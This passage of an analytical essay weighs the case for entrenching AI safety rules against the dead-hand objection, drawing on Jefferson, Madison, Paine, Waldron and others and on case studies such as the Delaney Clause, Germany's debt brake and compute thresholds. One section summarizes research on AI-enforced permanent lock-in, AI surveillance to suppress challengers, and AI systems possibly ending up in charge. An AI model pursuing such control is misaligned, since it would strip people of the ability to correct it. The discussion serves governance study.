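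A permanent ban on advanced AI could come closer. Ord thinks that humanity has enough time ahead of it to "end disease, poverty and injustice forever." If advanced AI turned out to be necessary for much of that, a permanent ban would destroy a large part of humanity's potential, and so might itself be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. With C and D equal, the earlier inputs favor entrenchment only if the rule has at least a 62 percent chance of being right. Many people, including some who would support a temporary ban, would put the chance that a permanent one is right well below that.

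Unlike extinction, a ban still leaves people alive who can try to lift it. A new constitution can undo even a constitutional ban. A fair estimate of D should therefore account for the chance that the ban lasts forever, which is small for most written rules.

Losses short of catastrophe can last too. Bostrom has suggested a rule of thumb, maxipok, that people who care about the far future should make reducing existential risk their sole priority. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject it in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They argue that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or of very little value, with little in between. They think many actions can change the long-term future without changing the risk of catastrophe. If they are right, a safety rule that averted disaster but left the world with a permanently unfair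 distribution of power, for example, would do great harm that counting catastrophes would not capture.

The most serious case is a rule that helps to make a bad regime permanent. To enforce a strict limit on AI development, a government has to know who owns large numbers of advanced chips, inspect how they are used and stop prohibited uses. If the government keeps advanced AI for itself, it also gains a tool that its opponents lack. Entrenching the limit may entrench these powers, and a later government could use them against its critics, helping to end the self-government that the rule was passed to protect.

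### Locks that AI could enforce

Until now, every entrenched rule has depended on people to uphold it, which is why Madison worried that written limits on power, which he called "parchment barriers," would not be enough. Advanced AI could remove that dependence for both good and bad rules.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution with artificial general intelligence could last for millions of years, and possibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They discuss whether such an institution is feasible and say little about how likely it is.

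The first of the argument's three parts concerns memory. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about new situations, but an institution could store AI systems that had discussed its purposes with the founders in great detail, and could consult unaltered copies whenever a hard case came up. Error-correcting codes and copies in many places would protect this record from decay and accident.

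The second part concerns loyalty. Human officials have their own interests, and their successors have different goals. AI systems could do the same jobs without either problem if developers learned to give them stable goals. The institution could test them in simulations, reset them regularly and have many copies vote on important decisions. The third part concerns defense. An institution that already dominated the world could run enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone else and prevent a serious challenge.

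Finnveden and colleagues check this against how states have fallen. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war, but a world government would have no outside enemies. Coups succeed when soldiers and officials stop obeying, which AI systems need not do. New technology has often upset old values, though it might not if one group already controlled everything that mattered. Leaders' deaths also bring change, but perhaps less than people suppose. The report cites an analysis finding that the average dictator would have held power only about four years longer without aging.

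The three authors consider the parts about memory and defense solid but are less sure about loyalty, since AI systems that keep learning might slowly change their goals. They also note that nobody yet knows how to reliably control the aims of advanced AI. Even if that problem is never solved, the outcome could still be permanent, because the systems themselves might end up in charge. Before the 2023 report came out, the blog Cold Takes, whose author believes that AI could make this the most important century in history, had listed lock-in among the weakest points of the case for that view. Its *Weak point in “most important century”* admitted that the claim had no in-depth technical report behind it and rested partly on Riedel's informal notes. The 2023 report filled much of that gap, although it is still an argument about technology that does not exist.

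If the argument is even roughly correct, it raises both sides of the test. C rises because a lapse in safety rules might let a small group take power and keep it forever, and D rises because a mistaken rule could last just as long. Suppose AI enforcement made repeal impossible, so that a′ and b′ both fell to zero. With the other inputs unchanged and p at 0.7, entrenchment would be worthwhile only if C exceeded 0.86D, compared with 0.69D for the weaker lock. The perfect lock has a higher threshold because the weaker one already stops most wrongful repeals, so the extra strength mainly blocks justified ones. A mistake that never ends would also increase D, making the condition harder to meet.

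Finnveden and colleagues also suggest a better use for durable institutions, making them stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Some stability of this kind may even be necessary, since a society that can change in any direction can also become one that never changes again. For AI safety, this would mean entrenching rules that protect the ability to correct mistakes, such as a ban on using AI systems to cancel elections or to enforce a law that voters have repealed. A legislature can be much more confident in such a ban than in a compute threshold. At p = 0.95, the earlier inputs would justify entrenching the ban even if wrongful repeal did only a tenth as much harm as wrongful retention. The drafters would still have to define the forbidden uses of AI in advance, and a vague definition could itself be a mistake that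 later voters could not fix.

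## The dead-hand objection and the replies to it

The dead-hand objection concerns who has the right to decide, so it applies even when a legislature has weighed the harms correctly and entrenched a good AI safety rule. It combines three complaints that writers often fail to distinguish. The complaint about authority is that nobody now living agreed to the rule. The complaint about error is that the people who wrote the rule knew less than the people who live under it. The complaint about legitimacy is that citizens obey laws they dislike partly because they can change them, so a law they cannot change has a weaker claim on their obedience.

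The complaints about error and authority need separate answers. Proof that the drafters were unusually well informed would answer the first but not the second. A rule that voters approved by a landslide last year has plenty of authority but could still be based on a mistake.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison from Paris on September 6, 1789, while the French were drafting a constitution. He asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, a question he thought nobody had raised before. His premise, which he considered self-evident, was that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living." A usufruct is a right to use property and take its income, usually for life, without using it up.

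Jefferson began with debt. If a man's debts could bind his land after his death, he could spend several generations' income in his own lifetime, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. Jefferson thought the same was true of nations. He imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoa to eat, drink and be merry, promising no interest for 19 years and 12⅝ percent a year forever after. (Lenders would need about that rate to earn 5 percent a year if the unpaid interest compounded.) Jefferson denied that the next generation would owe the Genoese anything.

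To work out how long a commitment could last, he first imagined a generation whose members are all born on the same day, reach 21 together and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for one. Because real generations overlap, he then let a commitment run until a majority of the adults alive when it began had died.

He worked out that date from the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths. He imagined a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and die at the ages in the table. It would have 617,703 members, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right."

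Jefferson anticipated the reply that a later generation can always repeal a law it dislikes. He thought the power of repeal would be enough only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, which he said was true of no form of government. Representation is unequal, he argued, factions capture legislatures, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal faces checks. Freitas-Groff's finding that American policies last largely because people stop paying attention to them supports Jefferson, since a law's survival through neglect does not show that people approve of it.

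Jefferson's argument rests mainly on authority, though his passage on repeal also raises a concern about legitimacy. It hardly depends on whether a law is mistaken, since he would let wise and foolish laws alike lapse. This makes it a weaker objection to entrenching AI rules than it first appears. Adults live longer now, so by a rough estimate his method would let a law last a little over 30 years in the United States. Congress could entrench a testing requirement for ten years without violating his principle, because most of the adults alive when it passed would still be alive when it ended. But ten years is a very long time in AI, so the objection that entrenchment can lock in mistakes would still apply in full.

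### Madison's reply

Jefferson's letter reached James Madison, then a member of the House of Representatives, early in 1790. Madison answered on February 4 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He called the idea a great one but doubted that it fitted "the course of human affairs." He divided government acts into constitutions, laws that contain binding promises, and ordinary laws.

His objections about constitutions were practical. A government remade every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age. Each deadline would create factions that might not otherwise exist, and if they could not agree, there might be no government.

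Madison also had an objection of principle where binding promises, such as public debts, were concerned. He argued that the living inherit land that earlier people improved, and owe something in return for the improvements. A debt that pays for repelling an invasion benefits the unborn as well as the living. Madison thought that the American debt of his day, most of it from the War of Independence, might have been incurred mainly for posterity. His test was that later generations should not owe more than earlier ones had given them.

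Advocates of entrenching an AI safety rule can argue that a generation that spares its successors a catastrophe has given them a great deal, and that the burden of complying with the rule could be a fair return for it. But this argument fails if the rule delays useful medicines and prevents nothing, because later people would bear the burden and get nothing in return. Unlike a debt, which ends once it is repaid, an entrenched rule with no end date can also keep burdening people after it stops benefiting them.

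Madison feared that if ordinary laws expired on a fixed date, property values would fall as the date approached, because most property rights depend on statutes and would lapse unless the legislature renewed those statutes in time. He also argued that the obstacles Jefferson saw to repealing a bad law would keep a legislature from renewing a good one. In today's Senate, 41 members could end a testing law that had to be renewed by refusing to close debate. Both men saw that legislatures have trouble acting, but they disagreed about whether it is worse for bad laws to stay or for good laws to lapse.

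Madison answered the complaint about authority by arguing that people who live under an established law and do not object to it have tacitly consented to it. Without tacit consent, he thought, a majority could not bind anyone either. In his view, majority rule comes from an agreement people made for convenience, not from nature, and before that agreement only a unanimous decision could bind everyone. A person who came of age would not be bound by earlier majorities' decisions unless tacit consent counted. He added that a society could require more than a majority in its fundamental constitution if it thought this wise, which helps the defenders of supermajority rules.

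Tacit consent is a weak defense of entrenched rules, though, because Madison inferred it only where there was no open dissent. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators vote to repeal an AI law and a two-thirds clause defeats them. Those 60 have dissented on the record. An entrenchment clause changes the outcome only in cases like this, when a majority of legislators wants to repeal a rule. The Intergenerational Justice Review's *Editorial* (2016) points out that constitutional rigidity may make no difference to a later generation that shares its predecessors' values. Tacit consent therefore supports an old law while nobody is trying to repeal it, but not when the clause affects the outcome.

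### Paine and Bentham

Thomas Paine wrote *The Rights of Man* in reply to Edmund Burke, the British politician who had attacked the French Revolution. Burke had quoted the Parliament of 1688, which submitted the English people and their descendants to William and Mary "for EVER." Paine accepted that this Parliament could bind itself and the people it represented, but he denied that any body could bind posterity. He called the wish to govern beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies."

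Paine makes the same complaint about authority but exempts ordinary laws. He thought that an old law keeps its force because the living have chosen not to repeal it, so that "the non-repealing passes for consent." A law that forbids its own repeal lacks this basis for its authority, because people cannot consent to a law by leaving it in place if they have no power to repeal it. Paine could have accepted an AI testing statute that stood for a hundred years while rejecting a clause that stopped Congress from repealing it. His argument is therefore more useful than Jefferson's to today's opponents of entrenchment, most of whom do not want every law to expire.

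The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham rejected natural rights and based his objection to unrepealable laws on the risk of error. He observed that earlier generations, though often credited with wisdom, had less experience to draw on than later ones. An unrepealable law takes a decision away from people who can see the facts and gives it to people who could only guess at them. He doubted that any legislator could know what the country would need in ten years, and that doubt applies especially to rules about a technology as young as AI.

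Bentham also thought that politicians appeal to permanence mainly when a law has turned out badly, because they could defend a good law on its merits. Safety advocates can fairly reply that a safety rule's merits are unusually hard to show to voters, because nothing visible happens when the rule prevents a disaster. But defenders of a rule that prevents nothing could give the same reply.

### A people at the mast

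The precommitment reply to the complaint about authority is that a people binds itself, as Ulysses did, rather than being bound by another group. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. The philosopher János Kis (2009) argues in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* that this does not violate Ulysses' freedom. Ulysses is thinking clearly when he gives the order and will not be when he begs for release. The crew are only carrying out his instructions, and being tied up lets him do what he really wants.

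The social theorist Jon Elster applied the idea of precommitment to constitutions in the 1970s. A people that foresees panic or temptation can write its basic principles into a document that is hard to amend, and have judges enforce them. Similarly, a country might agree in a calm year to test every powerful AI model, knowing that in a crisis, when a rival seems about to overtake it, its leaders will want to skip the tests.

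The legal theorist Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how a nation that rests its laws on consent can accept a founding agreement that is deliberately hard to change. As Kis summarizes the argument, a crowd of individuals cannot act together until it has settled on a way of making decisions, and it cannot decide anything if that procedure is always open to challenge. By making the procedure hard to change, the founders enable later generations to govern themselves. Holmes (1997), in *Passions and Constraint*, makes the related argument that a constitution can increase the state's capacity to solve problems by restricting the arbitrary power of officials.

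This reasoning supports rules about elections, terms of office and how a bill becomes law, but gives much less support to AI safety rules. Congress can hold debates and pass statutes with or without a compute threshold, so entrenching the threshold does not make later majorities better able to act.

### Disagreement among the crew

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer is obvious in the myth, but the philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued, most famously in *Precommitment and disagreement* (1998), that it is not obvious in politics.

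Ulysses had himself tied to the mast to guard against a brief failure of his own judgment, whereas a political community consists of many people who disagree, sincerely and for decades, about justice and the common good. If a legislature in 2040 wants to repeal a rule from 2027, the usual reason is that the balance of opinion has shifted. No one is entitled to treat the 2027 majority as the people's true voice and the 2040 majority as irrational. Entrenching the rule therefore lets one side of a disagreement bind the other.

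Kis reports two further replies by Waldron to the precommitment story. First, Waldron argued that panics pass quickly, so a procedure that delays the final vote would be enough to deal with them and would leave majority rule intact. Second, he objected to constitution writers who assume that future majorities will prey on minorities, and asked them to suppose instead that citizens will argue in good faith. If AI safety advocates fear one reckless vote during an arms race, requiring two votes several months apart would address that fear while restricting majorities much less than a permanent two-thirds rule. If they fear a slow loss of interest in safety, delay would not help, but the analogy with the Sirens would no longer fit either.

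Elster came to share some of these doubts. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he reexamined the view of constitutions as self-binding and concluded that framers usually try to bind other people, such as rivals and successors, more than themselves. He also quotes Spinoza, who compared Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks the established law. Those kings bind themselves, whereas a Congress that entrenches an AI law mostly restrains people who have not yet taken office.

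Kis accepts that politics has no counterpart to the difference between a sane Ulysses and a bewitched one, but he still defends precommitment. He argues that Waldron's objections would also condemn elected legislatures, which Waldron supports. Representatives are a tiny part of the population, they often disagree with most voters, and they take no binding instructions. If people can govern themselves through representatives despite this, sincere disagreement cannot rule out every arrangement that takes a decision away from the current majority. Kis instead justifies such arrangements on the ground that some procedures are more likely than others to reach correct decisions. Reasonable people could choose the better procedure knowing that it will sometimes defeat them, provided they keep it under adequate control.

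Kis wrote about judicial review, the power of courts to strike down legislation, but his argument can be extended to entrenched AI rules. Supporters would then need evidence that a two-thirds requirement leads to better decisions about AI than a simple majority does, and nobody has shown this.

The philosopher David Estlund (2000) found another limit to Waldron's position. Waldron holds that legitimate authority must accommodate disagreement only if it is reasonable or in good faith. Some objections are too crazy or vicious to count, so someone has to decide where the line falls. If a politician proposes to let AI systems choose the next government because his own party controls them, his opponents need not respect the proposal as a rival view of justice. But many critics of compute thresholds are sincere and well informed, and no plausible line would exclude them.

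### Handing change to the courts

Ulysses' crew had exact orders, but judges who enforce a constitution must decide for themselves what phrases such as "equal protection" require in cases the drafters never considered. Waldron took this as a reason to doubt that a people governs itself through its judges, and the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg based a broader case against entrenchment partly on the same worry.

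Schwartzberg's *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007) describes how democrats since ancient Athens have prided themselves on being able to change the law but have sometimes tried to restrict that ability. She uses "entrenchment" for irrevocable laws, so her argument applies most directly to eternity clauses, although a rule that is extremely hard to amend has similar effects. She denies that the urge to change basic laws usually comes from passion or weakness of will, which is what the comparison to Ulysses suggests. She finds that legislators have often used entrenchment to protect narrow interests and obvious injustices. The U.S. Constitution, for example, barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the slave trade.

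Schwartzberg argues that even at its best, entrenchment "merely shifts the locus of change from legislatures to courts." When nobody can amend a text, people who need it to change ask judges to read it differently. Suppose a constitution required "meaningful human control" of advanced AI, and a company ran a laboratory where thousands of AI systems do research and one person approves a summary of their work each evening. A judge would have to decide whether that person is in control, and voters who disliked the ruling could not reverse it by statute.

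This complaint is about legitimacy, but it also casts doubt on whether entrenchment protects against error, because judges would still change the clause in practice, and they know much less about AI than the agencies a legislature could consult. Brettschneider's review, *Democracy and Legal Change* (2008), describes Schwartzberg's further concern that citizens take less part in politics once crucial issues are beyond debate.

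Judges have long experience deciding whether officials counted votes properly or jailed a candidate unlawfully, so courts are well suited to applying a clause on those subjects. Judges have no comparable experience with model evaluations.

### People who cannot vote yet

The objection as described so far is about past generations binding living ones. But most of the people an AI catastrophe would affect may not have been born yet, and they have no vote on whether to pass a safety rule or repeal it.

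Suppose a legislature entrenches a rule in 2027, a majority wants to repeal it in 2040, and the repeal would lead to a disaster in 2070. The people of 2040 can complain that they never agreed to the rule, but people born after 2040 can make the same complaint about the repeal. Letting the living decide would free the people of 2040 from the 2027 rule without protecting the people of 2070 from the repeal.

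Jefferson's own premise supports this argument. The holder of a usufruct may not ruin the estate, and Jefferson worried that one generation would consume the income of those to come. A majority that runs a serious risk of human extinction for faster growth does something much worse than leaving later generations in debt. His principle gives it no right to take that risk, although he would also have denied the dead any right to stop it.

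Future people could also suffer from the safety rule itself. In *Constitutions and Future Generations*, the philosopher Axel Gosseries writes that the constitutional tools that better protect future people's rights also restrict their freedom to make their own rules. These tools include special voting thresholds, outright bans on amendment, and a requirement that one parliament declare a clause open to revision before an election and the next one revise it. The objection is stronger when the protection causes harm, as when an entrenched limit on AI outlasts the danger and delays a cure for people who had no part in adopting the limit. In *Legitimate Intergenerational Constitutionalism*, Iñigo González-Ricoy examines clauses meant to benefit future generations and finds the same two concerns, a threat to their sovereignty and a text that cannot adapt to new circumstances.

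Gosseries also questions whether the dead rule anyone. In *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?* he reasons that if only those who govern a people need its democratic consent, one must first ask whether a present generation can govern later ones. There is some reason to think it cannot, because laws need living officials to enforce them. If so, a legislature that passes a safety rule does not owe future people a vote on it, but it can still owe them protection from harm. That weakens the complaint about authority but not the complaint about error. The reasoning might change if AI systems came to enforce a rule without human cooperation, because a past generation could then govern a later one.

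He cites Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which in 2021 found fault with a climate law because it postponed so many emissions cuts until after 2030 that they would severely limit people's freedom. The judges used an earlier generation's constitution to restrain a living majority for the sake of later majorities. Advocates of AI entrenchment want something similar, and the case shows that a constitutional limit can widen later generations' choices as well as narrow them.

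Philosophers disagree about whether the constitution belongs to the living or to a people that spans generations. Alessandro Ferrara takes the second view, and holds that a constitutional court should represent the whole people, including past generations. Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, defends the authority of each living generation in turn. He argues partly from the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The dead are not affected by whether Congress keeps a testing law. Critics of his view worry that a constitution will change repeatedly if every living majority may remake it. Gosseries replies that this instability can justify caution without giving the past any democratic authority. On that view, the case for a durable AI rule has to rest on its results for the living and the unborn, not on the wishes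 of the people who wrote it.

Gosseries does not reject rigidity outright, and his earlier article *The intergenerational case for constitutional rigidity* (2014) looks for ways to justify it by appealing to fairness between generations. Jörg Tremmel's *Whose Constitution?* (2019) concludes that very rigid constitutions are incompatible with justice between generations because they reduce later people's sovereignty and welfare.

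### Which rules the replies can defend

The replies are much stronger for some AI rules than for others. The table compares a ban on using AI systems to cancel or rig elections with a compute threshold, assuming that repealing either one requires a two-thirds vote.

| Reply | Ban on using AI to cancel elections | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Later people inherit a benefit | Strong, since they inherit a working democracy | Holds only while the threshold prevents harm |
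| People consent by not objecting | Fails once a majority votes for repeal | Fails once a majority votes for repeal |
| Fixed procedures let a people act | Strong, since majorities need elections to form | Fails, since legislatures can act without it |
| The people binds itself | Plausible, since few voters want to lose the vote | Fails, since opponents disagree in good faith |
| Future people need protection | Strong, since it keeps their choices open | Uncertain, since they may suffer from the rule or its repeal |

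The ban also does better on error, since a compute threshold can go out of date much sooner than the case for holding elections.

Safety advocates can object that the threshold protects elections too, because if a company lost control of a very capable system, that could end self-government as surely as a coup would. This is a serious argument, but it shows only that the threshold's purpose deserves entrenchment. Critics mostly share that purpose but doubt that a compute threshold is a good way to achieve it. If any policy with a possible link to catastrophe counted as a condition of self-government, each party could entrench its whole program on that ground.

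A drafter could entrench the purpose and leave the means to ordinary statutes. A constitution might declare that no government may give up its final authority to an AI system, while Congress remained free to choose and revise the tests, thresholds and licenses that carry out the principle. Good-faith opponents would then lose very little. But the closer the clause came to requiring Congress to act, the more often courts would have to judge whether a particular testing law was adequate, and Schwartzberg's objection would apply again. A drafter can reduce that problem by writing the clause as a ban on government actions, since judges can enforce a ban on canceling an election much more easily than a duty to make AI safe.

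## Frozen technical judgments

Most safety rules combine a purpose with a technical judgment. For example, a legislature that wants to protect people from cancer may judge that no dose of a carcinogen is safe. New evidence can overturn the judgment without changing the purpose. But the text of the rule stays the same, so officials must keep enforcing a judgment that few experts still share.

Technical judgments written into law tend to go wrong in the same sequence. Legislators cannot directly measure what worries them, so they regulate something they can measure. At first the measure tracks the danger well, but then technology or circumstances change and it no longer does. Officials ask for room to adjust, and courts refuse because the wording is clear. Only an amendment can then fix the mistake, and the number of votes it needs affects how long the mistake lasts. An American food law and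 a German limit on borrowing have gone through the whole sequence, and the compute thresholds in today's AI laws have begun it.

### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a cancer-causing pesticide, in food. Representative James Delaney of New York said this had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked," according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Les v. Reilly* (9th Cir. 1992). Scientists told Congress that they had no way to determine a safe level for carcinogens, so a complete ban was reasonable.

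The ban was also easier to live with then, because chemists could not detect very small amounts. By the mid-1980s their methods reached parts per quadrillion and had found low levels of known carcinogens throughout the food supply, as Hutt (1985), a food and drug lawyer, described in *The Importance of Analytical Chemistry to Food and Drug Regulation*. According to a Michigan State University article (2021), lawmakers in 1958 were almost certainly not thinking of detecting one part per trillion, a millionth of one part per million. Better instruments had greatly widened what the clause covered, though its words had not changed. Francis (1992), of the University of Massachusetts, concluded that the clause was hopelessly obsolete and that Congress should replace it with a rule that ignored trivial risks.

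The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to read such an exception into the existing law. It had approved four pesticides for uses that left residues in foods such as raisins and cottonseed oil, before it had evidence that they caused cancer. In 1988 it listed all four as carcinogens but kept the approvals, because it considered the risk negligible. It also argued that strict enforcement could remove one pesticide while leaving a more dangerous one in use, because the law let a carcinogenic residue pass from a raw crop into processed food as long as processing did not concentrate it. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the wording was clear and that only Congress could change it. Another appeals court had refused a similar exception for color additives in 1987.

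In 1996, nine years after a National Academy of Sciences report described the paradox, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which moved pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause and required a "reasonable certainty of no harm" for both raw and processed food. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, growers, food processors, chemical suppliers and environmental groups widely supported the act. The clause still governed other additives, although many reports at the time said the act had repealed it.

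In January 2025 the FDA banned Red No. 3, a dye used in candy and frosting, even though it considered the dye safe. It acted under a parallel clause that Congress wrote for colorings in 1960. Two studies published in 1987 had found thyroid tumors in male rats that ate very large amounts of the dye. The FDA attributed the tumors to a hormonal mechanism specific to rats, and tests on female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs had found no cancer. It estimated that the highest human exposure was less than a hundredth of a dose that had caused no thyroid effects in the rats. In *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025), the FDA agreed that the dye met the general safety standard but revoked its approval "as a matter of law." It also refused to convene an advisory committee because applying the clause required no scientific judgment.

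Scientists had learned why the rats developed tumors, but under the clause, officials could not use that knowledge. Better detection played no part in this case.

If the dye ban was a mistake, it was an inexpensive one. The FDA estimates that food makers use Red No. 3 less than other certified colors, and it gave them until January 2027 to reformulate. Defenders of the clause can add that Congress made it rigid on purpose, after seeing the FDA use its discretion to allow Aramite. But the clause was an ordinary statute, and Congress still took 38 years to remove the part that had caused the most trouble. The 1996 act might have had enough support to clear a two-thirds requirement too, so the delay shows how long inertia alone can preserve an outdated rule.

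### The German debt brake

In 2009, after the financial crisis had pushed up public debt, Germany added a borrowing limit to its constitution. This debt brake capped the federal government's structural deficit, the part not caused by a temporary downturn, at 0.35 percent of GDP a year.

If a government borrows a fixed share of GDP every year, its debt eventually settles at about that share divided by the growth rate of GDP, including inflation. Under the 0.35 percent limit, with growth of 3 percent, debt settles at about 12 percent of GDP. Germany's debt in 2024 was a little over 60 percent, roughly the ceiling in the EU's rules. The limit therefore committed the country to a very low level of debt in the long run, however much it might later need to invest.

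The drafters let parliament suspend the limit in an emergency, and it did so during the pandemic. But in November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, much as the American court had stopped the EPA. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and Germany wanted to spend far more on defense. Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) campaigned to keep the debt brake and won the election of February 2025. Merz soon argued that defense had to be exempt from it, according to IamExpat, a news site for foreigners in Germany.

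An amendment needed two-thirds of both chambers. On March 18, 2025, the Bundestag, the elected lower house, passed it by 512 votes to 206, with 489 needed, according to *Lockerung der Schuldenbremse*, a page by the parliamentary monitoring site abgeordnetenwatch. The amendment exempted defense spending above 1 percent of GDP from the debt brake, allowed a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate investment, and let the states do some borrowing of their own. The CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats lacked two-thirds between them, so they negotiated with the Greens, who won changes to the bill, as the law firm Noerr explains in *German Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending* (2025).

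The outgoing parliament cast these votes. The newly elected Bundestag was due to meet a week later with 630 members, so an amendment would need 420 votes, and the same three parties had won 413 seats. The far-right AfD and the Left held 216 seats between them, just above the 211 needed to block an amendment. The Left also disliked the debt brake, but it opposed an exemption for military spending, so a blocking minority could have formed even though some of its members wanted looser limits.

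The procedure was legal because a German parliament keeps its powers until its successor meets, and the Constitutional Court refused to stop the vote. The case still fits awkwardly into the argument about democratic correctability. Germany corrected a rule that a large majority considered outdated, and the supermajority requirement forced the larger parties to bargain with a smaller one. But the correction came from a parliament that voters had just replaced, and a week later, in the new parliament, its supporters would have been seven votes short of the supermajority.

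### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for danger because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model against theft.

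The link between compute and danger weakens as developers learn to train more efficiently. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated, from language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement halves six times in four years, so a capability that initially took 10²⁶ operations would then take about 1.6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds.

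The estimate had a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by the estimate's lead author, Anson Ho, and other colleagues, puts models and many different tests on one scale. It found faster progress, though still broadly in line with earlier work. That makes the fast end of the range a better guide than the middle. If the requirement halves every five months, it falls about 780-fold in four years.

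| Compute requirement halves every | Reduction after four years | What took 10²⁶ now takes | What took 10²⁵ now takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 11 times | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.3 × 10²³ |
| 8 months | 64 times | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 5 months | 780 times | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

These figures describe general performance, which may not track a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that overall performance improves fairly predictably with more compute, but specific abilities can appear suddenly. Any threshold is therefore a rough guess even on the day a law passes.

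A threshold can also become too low. Kolt and colleagues report that the compute used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At the lower rate, if the leading models used 10²⁶ operations in one year, they would use 256 times as much four years later, or about 2.6 × 10²⁸. A law meant for a few leading developers would then cover many companies far behind them.

The right correction depends on what the threshold is for. With an eight-month halving time, legislators who want to keep catching a fixed capability should lower it to 1.6 × 10²⁴, while those who want to catch only the most advanced models should raise it to 2.6 × 10²⁸. These numbers differ by a factor of about 16,000, although a single number served both purposes when the law passed. Legislators might all agree that the threshold was out of date and still disagree about which way to move it. If changing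 it took a two-thirds vote, each side could block the other, and the outdated threshold would remain.

### Compute spent when a model is used

Both laws count the compute used to train a model. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but neither law counts the compute used to run the model after training. That omission mattered less before 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Kolt and colleagues describe how extra compute while a model is running gave models new abilities. OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, while earlier models had solved 2 percent. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to resist AI for several years.

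Suppose that longer reasoning lets a developer match an existing model's abilities with a tenth of the training compute. If the training compute needed for a given capability also halves every eight months, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.6 × 10²³ after four years. With five-month halvings, it would take about 1.3 × 10²². The real saving from longer reasoning surely varies by task. Users can also make a model reason for longer after its release, when regulators have already decided whether the law covers it.

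Counting all the compute used to run a model would not fix this, because a weak but popular model might use far more than a dangerous one that a single group runs for a week. Regulators would need to test what a model can do when it has a large amount of compute for one task.

### Updating the thresholds

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions, including the 10²⁶ figure, by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, and to recommend changes. The department must consider federal and international thresholds, comments from industry and researchers, and whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. Its recommendations have no legal effect unless the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it.

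The EU AI Act directs the European Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by three months. An update can therefore take effect without any action by elected politicians, which California requires.

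The EU figure is also only a presumption, so a developer above 10²⁵ can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its test results and number of users. It therefore has discretion that the FDA lacked with Red No. 3. Delaney distrusted such discretion, and a Commission under industry pressure could use it to raise the threshold or decline to designate a risky model.

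Kolt and colleagues observe that the AI Act will be difficult to amend, and that its mechanisms for adapting do not specify what information should lead to a change. They do not consider this necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency also have limits. However, it makes the system depend on the Commission's willingness to act.

A supermajority clause covering all of SB 53 would freeze the 10²⁶ compute threshold along with the duties, and a minority of legislators could block the changes the department recommends every year. Entrenching the EU's duties would do less damage if the Commission could still change the EU's compute threshold.

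### The case for leaving the rule out

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) proposes avoiding the problem by not writing such rules. Legislators usually act on a new technology early, when they know least about it, and Dickinson argues that their restrictions "ossify guesses into rules and punish deviation." He points out that after decades of research, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, and he sees little hope of writing wise laws about generative AI now. Large companies also have the most to gain from shaping detailed rules, so the rules may protect them from competitors.

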